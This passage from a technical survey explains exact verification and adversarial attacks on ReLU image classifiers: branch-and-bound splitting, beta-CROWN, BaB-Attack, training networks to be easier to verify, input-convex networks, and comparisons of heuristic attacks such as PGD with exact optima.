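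The algorithm can also minimise the distance directly, keeping the nearest attack found so far and discarding any case that cannot contain a nearer one. In the worked network, an attacker who already has the attack at distance 2 can ignore every input farther away, which narrows the ranges from the start. The case with $h_2$ active then gives the attack at 1.4.

### Choosing which neuron to split

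In the worked network, splitting $h_3$ first is a poor choice if the solver keeps the original range for $h_2$. The relaxed minimum lies at $x = -0.9$, exactly where the two new cases meet, so it stays at $-0.775$ in both, and the split doubles the work without improving the bound. The split does help if the solver recomputes the ranges. With $h_3$ inactive, the input to $h_2$ is at most 0.4, and the bound rises to 0.5. With $h_3$ active, $h_2$ must be active too, and the bound is 0.2.

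Solvers use quick estimates to choose which neuron to split. One rule, polarity, picks the neuron whose range is most balanced around zero. Another picks the neuron whose relaxed output is furthest from its true output. Both would choose $h_2$ here, because its range, $-1.7$ to $0.7$, is better balanced than that of $h_3$, $-2.1$ to $0.3$, and only $h_2$ has an output in the relaxed solution that differs from its true output. A widely used rule called BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the actual bounds for each split, and keeps the best.

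The choice is still an active research topic, and *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes it as a remaining problem. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ between $-1$ and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, in which the solver asks whether

$$-\max(2x_1,\, 0) + \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0)$$

can be $-0.5$ or lower. If the solver splits the first ReLU, the inactive case requires $x_1 \le 0$. The second ReLU is then inactive too, so the output is 0, and the solver can discard the case. If it splits the second ReLU first, the first one can still take either state in both cases, and the solver has to split again.

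Swisa and Katz use reinforcement learning to train a program to choose the splits. The program receives the ranges of the unfixed neurons, their scores under existing rules, and a summary of the search so far. Each split incurs a penalty equal to the number of further splits the case required, divided by the largest number possible. The program first learns to imitate the existing rules, then improves by trial and error. Training takes about two hours in total.

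They added it to the Marabou verifier and tested it on the aircraft networks, using 180 safety questions and 3,000 questions about robustness in an $L_\infty$ ball. They used about 5% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. The learned rule solved more problems than any of three fixed rules and reduced the average time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the setting. On the robustness questions, it was faster than polarity even though it needed slightly more iterations. All the robustness questions concerned a single network, and every network had only five inputs, so the experiment does not show that the rule would help on image classifiers or transfer between networks.

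The solver also chooses the order in which it takes cases from the list, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) studies. With a fixed rule for choosing neurons, this order does not change the number of cases when no attack exists, because the solver has to settle them all. When an attack exists, a good order can let the solver find it early and skip the remaining cases.

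### Learning from conflicts

Some combinations of states are impossible. In the worked network, $h_2$ can be inactive only if $x \ge -0.5$, and $h_3$ can be active only if $x \le -0.9$, so no input gives both. When Reluplex finds a contradiction like this, it identifies which splits caused it. In an example from Katz and colleagues, a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, so the solver can undo the last three at once without trying their other sides. This technique, called conflict analysis, comes from solvers for logic problems.

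Solvers of this kind can also store the contradiction as a lemma, a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. A lemma about two neurons rules out a quarter of all activation patterns. It also stays valid in any smaller ball around the same input, because the smaller ball contains no new inputs. A binary search for the minimal perturbation can therefore reuse its lemmas when the budget shrinks, but must recheck them when it grows.

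### Fast bounds that respect the splits

Branch and bound works with any relaxation, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out, so the solver can compute either a few tight bounds or many fast ones. Bound propagation is much faster than linear programming and runs well on GPUs, but in its basic form it cannot make full use of the splits. It can replace a fixed ReLU with the right linear function, but it still minimises over the whole ball, including inputs that violate the splits.

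For example, in the worked network with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, bound propagation for the case where $h_3$ is active, using the original range for $h_2$, gives the lower bound $-3.7 - 3.25x$ on the margin. The minimum of this bound over the whole ball is $-7.6$, at $x = 1.2$, but the case contains only inputs with $x \le -0.9$.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by adding the split constraints to the bound. If a case requires $z \ge 0$, the method subtracts $\beta z$ from the lower bound, where $\beta \ge 0$. This can only lower the bound for inputs in the case, so it stays valid there. Outside the case, where $z$ is negative, subtracting $\beta z$ raises the bound, so those inputs no longer lower the minimum. If a case requires $z \le 0$, the method adds $\beta z$ instead.

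In the example, $z = -x - 0.9$, and the new bound is

$$-3.7 - 3.25x - \beta(-x - 0.9) = -3.7 + 0.9\beta + (\beta - 3.25)\,x.$$

With $\beta = 3.25$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is $-0.775$, the same as the linear program gives for this case. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed ranges, the best choice of $\beta$ and the slopes $\alpha$ always gives the optimum of the linear program with the split constraints. They search for good values with gradient steps and can stop at any time, because every choice gives a valid bound.

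The method can beat a linear program with fixed ranges because it can use splits in earlier layers to tighten the ranges in later ones. A tighter range has the same benefit in the worked network, although its two units are in the same layer. The bound rises from $-0.775$ to 0.2 once the solver uses the fact that $h_2$ must be active when $h_3$ is.

The method also makes impossible cases easy to detect. If $h_2$ is inactive and $h_3$ is active, it adds $\beta(-x - 0.5)$ for the first constraint and subtracts $\beta(-x - 0.9)$ for the second. With the same $\beta$ for both, the total change is $0.4\beta$ at every input, so the bound grows without limit as $\beta$ increases and the solver can discard the case. Ordinary bound propagation would miss many such contradictions, so it needs a linear-programming solver to guarantee a final answer.

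Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. The table shows average results for two of the networks, Base and Deep.

| Method | Base: seconds | Base: cases | Base: timed out | Deep: seconds | Deep: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 | 39% |
| Bound propagation without split constraints | 695 | 119,523 | 17% | 106 | 1% |
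| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% | 6.1 | 0% |
| β-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 118 | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 | 0% |

On the Base network, β-CROWN was faster because it settled over 2,000 cases per second, while the linear programs took more than two seconds per case. The better branching rule then cut the number of cases by more than half. Part of the speed difference is due to hardware, because the linear programs ran on CPUs and β-CROWN on a GPU. Wang and colleagues also took the times in the first two rows from earlier papers.

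If β-CROWN stops early, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still valid, so the method also competes with pure relaxations. Wang and colleagues ran it on the MNIST networks that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues had used, with the same 1,000 images. On the small convolutional network, the linear program with cuts had verified 436 images, and β-CROWN verified 727. Attacks left at most 732 images that could be robust, so only five were still undecided. On the network with five hidden layers of 100 units, listed as 6 × 100 in the previous section, the number of verified images rose from 429 to 699, but 143 images were still undecided. (For this network, an integer-programming solver spent most of the allotted time computing some of the ranges.)

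### Turning the search into an attack

A verifier usually splits the case with the worst bound first. This settles many cases near the top of the search but seldom fixes enough neurons to reach a single linear region, which an attacker wants to do quickly. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which fixes several neurons at once and compares the resulting cases using β-CROWN's bounds. It discards every case with a positive bound, picks a limited number of the others at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and repeats the process from there. An MILP solver searches the most promising cases for an adversarial example.

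BaB-Attack also uses the results of failed gradient attacks. It keeps a pool of inputs on which the margin is small but still positive, and records the activation pattern of each. If a neuron has the same state on nearly all of these inputs, the method fixes it in that state during the search described above.

A second search starts from one of the inputs in the pool, fixes most of its activation pattern, and frees the neurons whose states differ across the pool. An MILP solver then finds the lowest margin over all combinations of the free neurons' states. With $k$ free neurons, this covers up to $2^k$ linear regions in one problem, whereas the random search of Croce and Hein solves one region at a time.

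Zhang and colleagues compared BaB-Attack with an MILP attack that uses Gurobi, giving each method an hour per image. They tested on images where three strong attacks had failed, including gradient attacks with 500 random restarts, and which a leading verifier had failed to prove robust. Seven of their eight networks had such images, but one of the seven, trained with a certified defence, had only one, and they left that network out of the comparison. The other six were adversarially trained.

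| Network | Unsettled images | Attacked by MILP | Average seconds | Attacked by BaB-Attack | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 66 | 20 | 36 |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 | 32 | 167 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 989 | 3 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 867 | 1 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 | 6 | 108 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 | 26 | 66 |

The averages exclude images on which the method timed out. The search from the pool contributed most of the success. On MNIST B, the guided search from the top found attacks on only 6 images by itself, and on 31 with the search from the pool added.

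These results prove that gradient attacks miss some adversarial examples, even with many restarts. They do not show how many, because BaB-Attack found attacks on only 88 of the 3,200 unsettled images in the table, and the other 3,112 may still have adversarial examples that it did not find within the hour. BaB-Attack could in principle continue until it had settled every case, but Zhang and colleagues designed it to find attacks quickly.

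## Networks trained or built to make the attack easier to solve

Training can make a network easier for the solvers described so far by giving them fewer cases to try or a tighter relaxation to start from. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and stable neurons add none, so each neuron that training makes stable halves the maximum number of cases. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, therefore expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

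### Penalising unstable neurons

A neuron is stable when the limits $l$ and $u$ on its input have the same sign. The product of the two signs would make a natural training signal, but it is constant except where it jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues replace it with a smooth penalty for each neuron,

$$-\tanh(1 + lu),$$

and add the sum of these penalties to the training loss. In the worked network with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the penalty is almost $-1$ for $h_1$, which is stable, $-0.35$ for $h_3$ and $0.19$ for $h_2$. It changes fastest where $lu = -1$, so it has little effect on a neuron whose range extends far to both sides of zero.

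Training needs the bounds $l$ and $u$ at every step, and solving linear programs for them would take too long. Xiao and colleagues instead use interval arithmetic, which consists of matrix multiplications and works with ordinary backpropagation. Its ranges are too wide, so the penalty applies to some stable neurons as well as every unstable one. To reduce this error, they treat neurons that are always active as linear, which lets terms cancel. For example, if $x$ is between 0 and 1, the outputs $x + 2$ and $-x + 2$ range over 2 to 3 and 1 to 2. Plain interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, but adding the expressions first cancels $x$ and gives exactly 4.

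The test of the penalty used a small convolutional MNIST network, the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, and an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Each row of the table adds one change to the training method in the row above.

| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable neurons, on average | Seconds to solve | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 2,970 | 19.00% |
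| + $L_1$ penalty on the weights | 99.00% | 505 | 22.0 | 82.17% |
| + removal of very small weights | 98.99% | 503 | 11.7 | 89.13% |
| + removal of rarely switching ReLUs | 98.94% | 278 | 6.4 | 91.58% |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 0.49 | 94.33% |

The solver had two minutes per image, except in the first row, where it had an hour and attempted only 100 images. A gradient attack left about 95% of the images correctly classified in every row, so there is no sign that the networks became more robust. The share of images proved robust rose because the solver finished more often. In the last row it finished on nearly every image, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 94.33% and 94.38%.

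Xiao and colleagues attribute the first large gain to sparse weights, which leave the solver with fewer variables. But the $L_1$ penalty also removed two-thirds of the unstable neurons, so the experiment does not separate the two effects. The last two rows better isolate the effect of the stability penalty, which cut solving time by a factor of 13 and lowered test accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. These times exclude computing ranges and building the integer program, which took 9.6 seconds without the penalty and 5.0 with it. With those steps included, the speed-up is a factor of three.

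The stability penalty reduced test accuracy much more on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, from 50.69% to 40.45%. It also reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54 and raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09% to 20.27%. The network trained with the penalty may still be less robust than the one trained without it, because its robust accuracy is at most 22.74%, while that of the other network could be anywhere between 7.09% and 31.28%.

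Solving time also depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. This CIFAR-10 network took 22 seconds per image with 54 unstable neurons, whereas the last MNIST network took half a second with 101. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some problems with few binary variables are still slow, and leave the reason as an open question.

### Training against a relaxed bound

Wong and Kolter train the network directly on the lower bound that their relaxation gives for each margin, without counting unstable neurons. For every training image, the method computes this bound against each rival class, then computes the usual classification loss as if the margins were equal to the bounds. The result is an upper bound on the loss at any perturbed image within the budget. Every step is differentiable, including the computation of the hidden neurons' ranges, so gradient descent can reduce this upper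 bound.

Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional MNIST network in this way with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The bound proved that at most 5.82% of test images were misclassified or open to attack, and a gradient attack showed that at least 4.11% were. With ordinary training, the same bound certified no images, and the gradient attack gave an error of 81.68%. Their method raised the error on unmodified images from 1.07% to 1.80% on MNIST, and from 9.36% to 21.73% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The MNIST network took five hours to train on one GPU, which they estimated was 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training.

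The formula for the bound explains why these networks have tighter relaxations. An unstable neuron that lowers the margin reduces the bound by its weight times $-ul/(u-l)$, the most that the triangle can overstate the neuron's output. Training can shrink this term by narrowing the neuron's range, moving the range to one side of zero, or reducing the weight. In the trained MNIST network, few neurons in any layer were unstable, and about 90% of the third layer's neurons were always inactive. The bound also contains the term $\varepsilon\|c\|_1$, which acts as an $L_1$ penalty on $c$, the gradient of the affine lower bound. Many of the network's filters became sparse, and some had only zero weights.

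A small change to the worked network has the same effect. Move the bend of $h_2$ from $-0.5$ to $-1.2$ and change its weight in the margin from $-6$ to $-27$:

$$g(x) = 5 - h_1 - 27\max(-x - 1.2,\, 0) + 4h_3.$$

The new network gives every input the same label as the old one, and its nearest attack is still at $-1.4$. But $h_2$ is now stable for $\varepsilon = 1.2$, and the triangle relaxation gives the exact lowest margin, 0.8. For the old network it gave $-0.775$, which did not prove robustness. The largest $\varepsilon$ the relaxation can certify rises from about 1.01 to about 1.33. Two networks with the same architecture and the same labels can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify.

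### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly train with interval arithmetic, the loosest of the common bounds. Tighter relaxations are better for checking a finished network but have given worse results in training, which researchers attribute partly to a less smooth loss. The leading methods minimise a mixture of the interval bound and the loss on an adversarial example found by gradient steps, because the first overstates the worst-case loss and the second understates it. The mixture is not a guaranteed upper bound on that loss, so a separate solver has to verify the network after training.

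Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared these methods using the same architecture and carefully tuned settings, because earlier papers had often used different solvers and poorly tuned baselines. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, built on that benchmark. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as an adversarially trained teacher network gives on the originals, and adds the interval loss to the training objective.

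The table gives their results in the $L_\infty$ norm and, for comparison, the benchmark's accuracy for ordinary training. All the networks have the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images classified correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and certified accuracy is the share that a solver proves robust. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

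| Dataset and budget | Ordinary: clean | Teacher: clean | Teacher: attacked | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: attacked | AD-CERT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
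| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The attacked and certified accuracies of the AD-CERT networks differ by at most 3.31 percentage points, so their true robust accuracy is known to within that margin. The solver failed to prove the teachers robust on any of the first ten test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Both groups of networks have the same architecture, so the difference must come from their trained weights. This is good evidence that the difficulty of an exact attack depends on a network's weights as well as its architecture.

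This result is not evidence that ordinary trained networks are easy to solve. The solver failed on the teacher networks, which were not trained to make solving easier, even though many of their images withstood strong attacks. The teachers' result also covers only ten images per network, and a timeout does not establish whether an image is robust.

AD-CERT's certified accuracies were the highest reported for ReLU networks in all five settings, but some of the gains were small. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval training tuned by Mao and colleagues reached 35.28% certified accuracy, 0.56 points below AD-CERT, although its clean accuracy was five points lower. SortNet, which is not built from ReLUs, did better than both, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy. Its layers limit how fast its output can change, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*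 (2026) describes methods of this type as the undisputed leaders at this radius.

The choice of method also shifts the balance between clean and certified accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* introduced CC-Dist, which trains the second network to match the teacher's internal features instead of its class probabilities. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist reached 43.78% clean accuracy, almost four points more than AD-CERT, and 27.88% certified accuracy. In AD-CERT, the balance depends on the weight given to the interval loss. Melis and colleagues lowered this weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, and clean accuracy rose as the weight fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the weight was too small to keep the network verifiable.

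### Networks that are convex in their input

Another approach is to restrict the architecture so that the non-convex part of the attack disappears in one direction. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, define a network with layers

$$h^{(i+1)} = \max\big(W^{(i)} h^{(i)} + C^{(i)} x + b^{(i)},\, 0\big),$$

in which every entry of $W^{(i)}$ is zero or positive. The weights $C^{(i)}$, which act directly on the input, may have any sign. The last layer follows the same rule but has no ReLU.

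The output is convex in $x$. With one hidden layer, this is the earlier result for margins in which every unit has a non-negative weight. A further ReLU preserves convexity because it is convex and nondecreasing, so the result extends to any depth. Max pooling and convolutions with non-negative weights also preserve convexity.

An ordinary network can pass a number through a hidden layer unchanged as $\max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0)$, but this uses a negative weight, which the sign restriction rules out. The direct connections partly make up for the restriction by giving the deeper layers the original input.

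If the margin of the correct class is an input-convex network, the sign rule for one hidden layer extends to every layer, because setting any unit's output too high can only raise the margin. The set of successful attacks is then convex, and a single convex program finds the nearest one. Amos and colleagues designed these networks for other tasks, such as filling in missing parts of images by minimising the output over the input. They note that this minimisation is a linear program, but find gradient-based methods more practical.

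An attack that has to raise the convex function instead of lowering it can still be NP-hard. For example, an input-convex network can compute the sum of $|x_i - x_j|$ over the edges of a graph, using two ReLUs with positive output weights for each term. The maximum of this sum over the unit cube is NP-hard to compute, because it equals the maximum of the sum of squares in the earlier graph example. An attacker who starts at the centre of the cube, where the sum is zero, and has to raise it to a given threshold with an $L_\infty$ budget of $\tfrac12$ must solve this problem.

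### Protecting only one class

When attackers want only one kind of mistake, the attack needs to be easy to solve in only one direction. For example, a spammer wants a filter to accept spam, and has no reason to make it reject ordinary mail. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-class classifier for this situation. The classifier applies a simple feature map $\varphi$ to the input, followed by an input-convex network $g$, and predicts the protected class when $g(\varphi(x)) > 0$.

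A convex function never falls below its tangent, which gives a lower bound on the distance to an attack without any solver. Suppose that $\varphi$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$. Then a perturbation $\delta$ changes the features by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and the tangent falls by at most $L\|\delta\|\,\|\nabla g\|_*$, where the last factor is the dual norm of the gradient at $\varphi(x)$. No attack on the protected class exists within

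$$\|\delta\| < \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{L\,\|\nabla g(\varphi(x))\|_*}.$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass, and works for any $L_p$ norm with $p \ge 1$.

The bound can be far below the true distance. Without $h_2$, the worked network's margin is the convex function $2 - x + 4h_3$, and the nearest attack is always at $x = 2$. From $x = 0$, the margin is 2 and the slope is $-1$, so the formula gives the exact distance of 2. From $x = -1$, the margin is 3.4 and the slope is $-5$, so the formula gives 0.68, but the true distance is 3. A linear program would find the true distance in both cases.

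To tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, Pfrommer and colleagues use the features $x - \mu$ and $|x - \mu|$, where $\mu$ is the average colour of the dataset. These features make the classifier more flexible. The lower bound still holds, but the margin may no longer be convex in the image, so the exact attack may not be a convex program.

On this task, computing the bound took 0.0018 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier, took 9.1 seconds to check a single radius, even though Pfrommer and colleagues used a smaller network for it to keep the time manageable. The certified $L_1$ distances were similar to or better than those of the other methods on all four datasets, while the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances were comparable but not the best. Clean accuracy was high on the two easier tasks, distinguishing the digits 3 and 8 and detecting one family of malware. Distinguishing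 cats from dogs was harder, and without the feature map the network reached only 73.4% accuracy even on its training images.

### Whether easier networks are less expressive

A network may be easy to verify only because it computes a simpler function, in which case verification is no easier for the functions people want to use. Xiao and colleagues accept that too large a stability penalty reduces what the network can represent, but suggest that accuracy can stay high because most networks have more parameters than they need.

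The MNIST results support this reply, since stability lowered accuracy by 0.26 points and AD-CERT was at most 0.65 points less accurate than ordinary training. The objection is much stronger on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 91.27% with ordinary training, 73.55% for the teacher and 53.69% for AD-CERT. The drop from ordinary training to the teacher came with adversarial training, which did not make the network verifiable, so only the further drop of about 20 points to AD-CERT can be due to making verification easier. At 2/255 the corresponding drops were 2.6 and 9.5 points. Xiao and colleagues also suggest, from their CIFAR-10 results, that a robust classifier for these images may need more unstable neurons.

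Despite these drops, the architecture may be able to represent an accurate, easily verified network that training failed to find. In the modified worked network, stability changed no labels but required a much steeper slope just outside the ball.

Input-convex networks cannot represent some functions. The inputs that such a network assigns to the unprotected class form a convex set, so in the worked example it cannot give the rival class both of its intervals without also giving it the inputs between them. An input-convex network could produce the same labels, apart from ties, if the rival class were the protected one.

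This restriction may matter less for images. Pfrommer and colleagues could not rebuild any cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set as a weighted average of the dog images, or any dog image as a weighted average of the cat images. The convex hull of the dogs therefore contains no cats, and they prove that some input-convex ReLU network classifies the whole training set correctly, though it might still do badly on new images. Current training methods do not find such a network, as the 73.4% training accuracy shows, and Pfrommer and colleagues pose finding one as an open problem.

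## Heuristic attacks measured against the true optimum

An exact solver finds the smallest distance from an image to an adversarial example. Subtracting this from the distance a heuristic attack finds for the same image and network gives the heuristic's error, which a loose lower bound would overstate. Researchers have made such comparisons on small networks, mainly for projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

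### Two attacks as local search

PGD works on the fixed-budget form of the problem. It starts at the original image, or at a random point in the ball around it, and repeats the update

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla \ell(x_i))\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the closest allowed image. In this $L_\infty$ version, every pixel moves by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The fast signed-gradient attack takes one such step, and PGD takes many.

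Projecting onto the allowed set is easy because the set is convex. In the $L_\infty$ norm, the projection only clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. In the $L_2$ norm, it scales any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$ down to length $\varepsilon$, with some extra work for the pixel limits. The objective is harder to handle because on a ReLU network it can have local minima.

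Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the minimum-distance form. For a target label $t$, it minimises

$$\|x' - x\| + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\, 0\Big)$$

by gradient descent and repeats the descent for several values of $c$. There is no ball to project onto, and the attack also avoids the pixel limits by writing each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any number $w$. Every constraint has then gone, but the objective is still not convex.

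Both attacks fail to find the closest adversarial example on the worked network when they start from $x = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, PGD stops at $x = 1.5$, where the margin is 0.5, and misses the adversarial example at $x = -1.4$. Carlini and Wagner's attack continues to $x = 2$, which is 1.43 times the minimal perturbation.

Random starting points help because PGD moves left and succeeds from any start to the left of $-0.5$, and those starts make up a third of the ball. Ten independent, uniformly random starts all fail with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%.

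Restarts can help much less when there are more inputs. Suppose five inputs each feed their own copy of the worked network, and the margin is the sum of the copies' margins. An input that ends on the right contributes 0.5 and one that ends on the left contributes $-0.1$, so PGD succeeds only if all five end on the left. This happens with probability $(1/3)^5$, or one in 243, so all ten starts fail 96% of the time. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, though they do not act independently as these five do.

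### The average gap

Carlini and colleagues attacked each of ten MNIST images towards all nine wrong labels, which gave 90 problems for each combination of network and norm. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 97%. They also tested a version adversarially trained with PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack supplied the first upper bound for each problem, and Reluplex then narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds by binary search, as described earlier. Reluplex handled only $L_\infty$ distances at the time, so for $L_1$ the team wrote each absolute value as $|x| = \max(2x, 0) - x$. This slowed the solver because it adds one ReLU per pixel, several times as many as the network itself has.

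| Network and norm | Problems solved | Carlini and Wagner's distance | Minimal distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $L_\infty$ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, $L_1$ | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_\infty$ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, $L_1$ | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column appears to average the improvement on each problem, which would explain why it can exceed the difference between the two average distances. Carlini and colleagues set the second row aside because it covers only six problems. They conclude from the other rows that attacks with many gradient steps come close to the optimum, and that this supports using such attacks in adversarial training.

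Croce and Hein compared four attacks with the optimum in the $L_2$ norm on two networks, using the first 50 MNIST test images. One network had a single hidden layer of 50 units, and the other had two hidden layers of 50 and 15 units. The table gives each attack's distance divided by the exact distance computed by a mixed-integer solver.

| Attack | One hidden layer: average | Worst | Two hidden layers: average | Worst |
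|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region search | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |

L-BFGS came last on the first network but beat both DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack on the second, so a ranking from one network may not hold on another. The random search over linear regions found the optimum every time. It took about two seconds per image on the first network and half a second on the other, while the solver took more than 1,000 seconds. However, Croce and Hein warn that their version of the solver may have been inefficient.

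The largest comparison is by Marro and Lombardi, who used 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset they trained three architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues. They ran seven $L_\infty$ attacks on every image, kept the closest adversarial example, and then ran the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues for up to two hours. This took about 45,000 core-hours in total.

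The closest result from the seven attacks was on average 4.09% farther than the optimum on MNIST and 2.21% farther on CIFAR-10. The excess was less than one brightness level, or 1/255, for 79.8% of MNIST images and 98.4% of CIFAR-10 images. A faster version of the same attacks ran in eight hours on one desktop computer and did about as well, with averages of 4.65% and 2.04%.

### Large errors on individual images

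The errors on some images are much larger than these averages. Croce and Hein plotted all 50 ratios for the two best pairings of a standard attack with a network. In both, the attack was close to optimal on about 70% of the images and clearly worse on the other 30%. For Carlini and Wagner's attack on the first network, the average excess of 2.7% therefore corresponds to about 9% on those 30%.

Carlini and colleagues found many problems on which the exact adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the original image than the best heuristic one. They traced the gap to local minima. When they started gradient descent a small step from the original image towards the exact example, it converged to the exact example. Steps in random directions did not help much. The five-input network above behaves similarly, since most random starts leave at least one input on the wrong side.

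When the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for many others too. On the adversarially trained network, the exact examples for one image of a 9 were 21% to 47% closer than the heuristic ones for every target label. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest example for most of the targets. Attacking all nine wrong labels and keeping the closest result is therefore a weaker safeguard than nine independent attempts would be.

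In Marro and Lombardi's experiment, the average excess also varied between networks, from 0.26% on a CIFAR-10 network trained with the stability penalty to 8.76% on an adversarially trained MNIST network with 3,098 parameters. On that MNIST network, fewer than half of the distances were within one brightness level of the optimum.

Marro and Lombardi argue that a predictable error matters less than its size suggests. Their proposed defence, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on each incoming image and flags the image if it finds an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$. For this purpose, an attack that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be as good as an exact one, because the defender could correct for the error. They fitted a straight line to predict the exact distance from the heuristic one, and on average it accounted for 99.2% of the variation on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.

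They also fitted lines meant to lie below the exact distance for 99% of images, as a cautious defender would need. The exact distance fell below the line for 0.91% to 1.22% of held-out images, depending on the network, which is close to the intended 1%. This is good evidence that a corrected heuristic can estimate robustness well on ordinary test images. But fitting the line requires exact distances for the same network, and the 1% rate was measured on images drawn from the test set, so it may not hold for inputs that an attacker has chosen to fall among the exceptions.

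### Why a pool of attacks does better

No single attack in Marro and Lombardi's experiment was nearly as accurate as all seven combined. The table shows the average excess for each attack alone and for the other six combined, using the stronger settings.

| Attack | MNIST: alone | MNIST: pool without it | CIFAR-10: alone | CIFAR-10: pool without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.98% | 4.26% | 19.36% | 2.50% |
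| Basic iterative method | 10.90% | 4.35% | 19.97% | 2.21% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.52% | 4.65% | 10.67% | 3.83% |
| DeepFool | 21.59% | 4.33% | 6.11% | 4.02% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 18.50% | 6.76% | 509% | 2.54% |
| Fast signed gradient | 44.43% | 4.09% | 31.80% | 2.21% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 4.09% | 1,207% | 2.21% |

The basic iterative method is essentially PGD started from the original image. It found an adversarial example for only 92% of the CIFAR-10 images, and its average for that dataset excludes the other 8%.

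An attack's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it improves the pool. On MNIST, PGD alone was much closer to the optimum than Brendel and Bethge's attack, but removing PGD barely changed the pool's excess, while removing Brendel and Bethge's attack raised it from 4.09% to 6.76%. Brendel and Bethge's attack starts at a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original, whereas most of the others start at or near the original and search for a misclassified image. It probably succeeds on many of the images where the others get stuck. On the worked network, an attack that started at $-3$ and moved towards the original would stop at $-1.4$, the nearest adversarial example.

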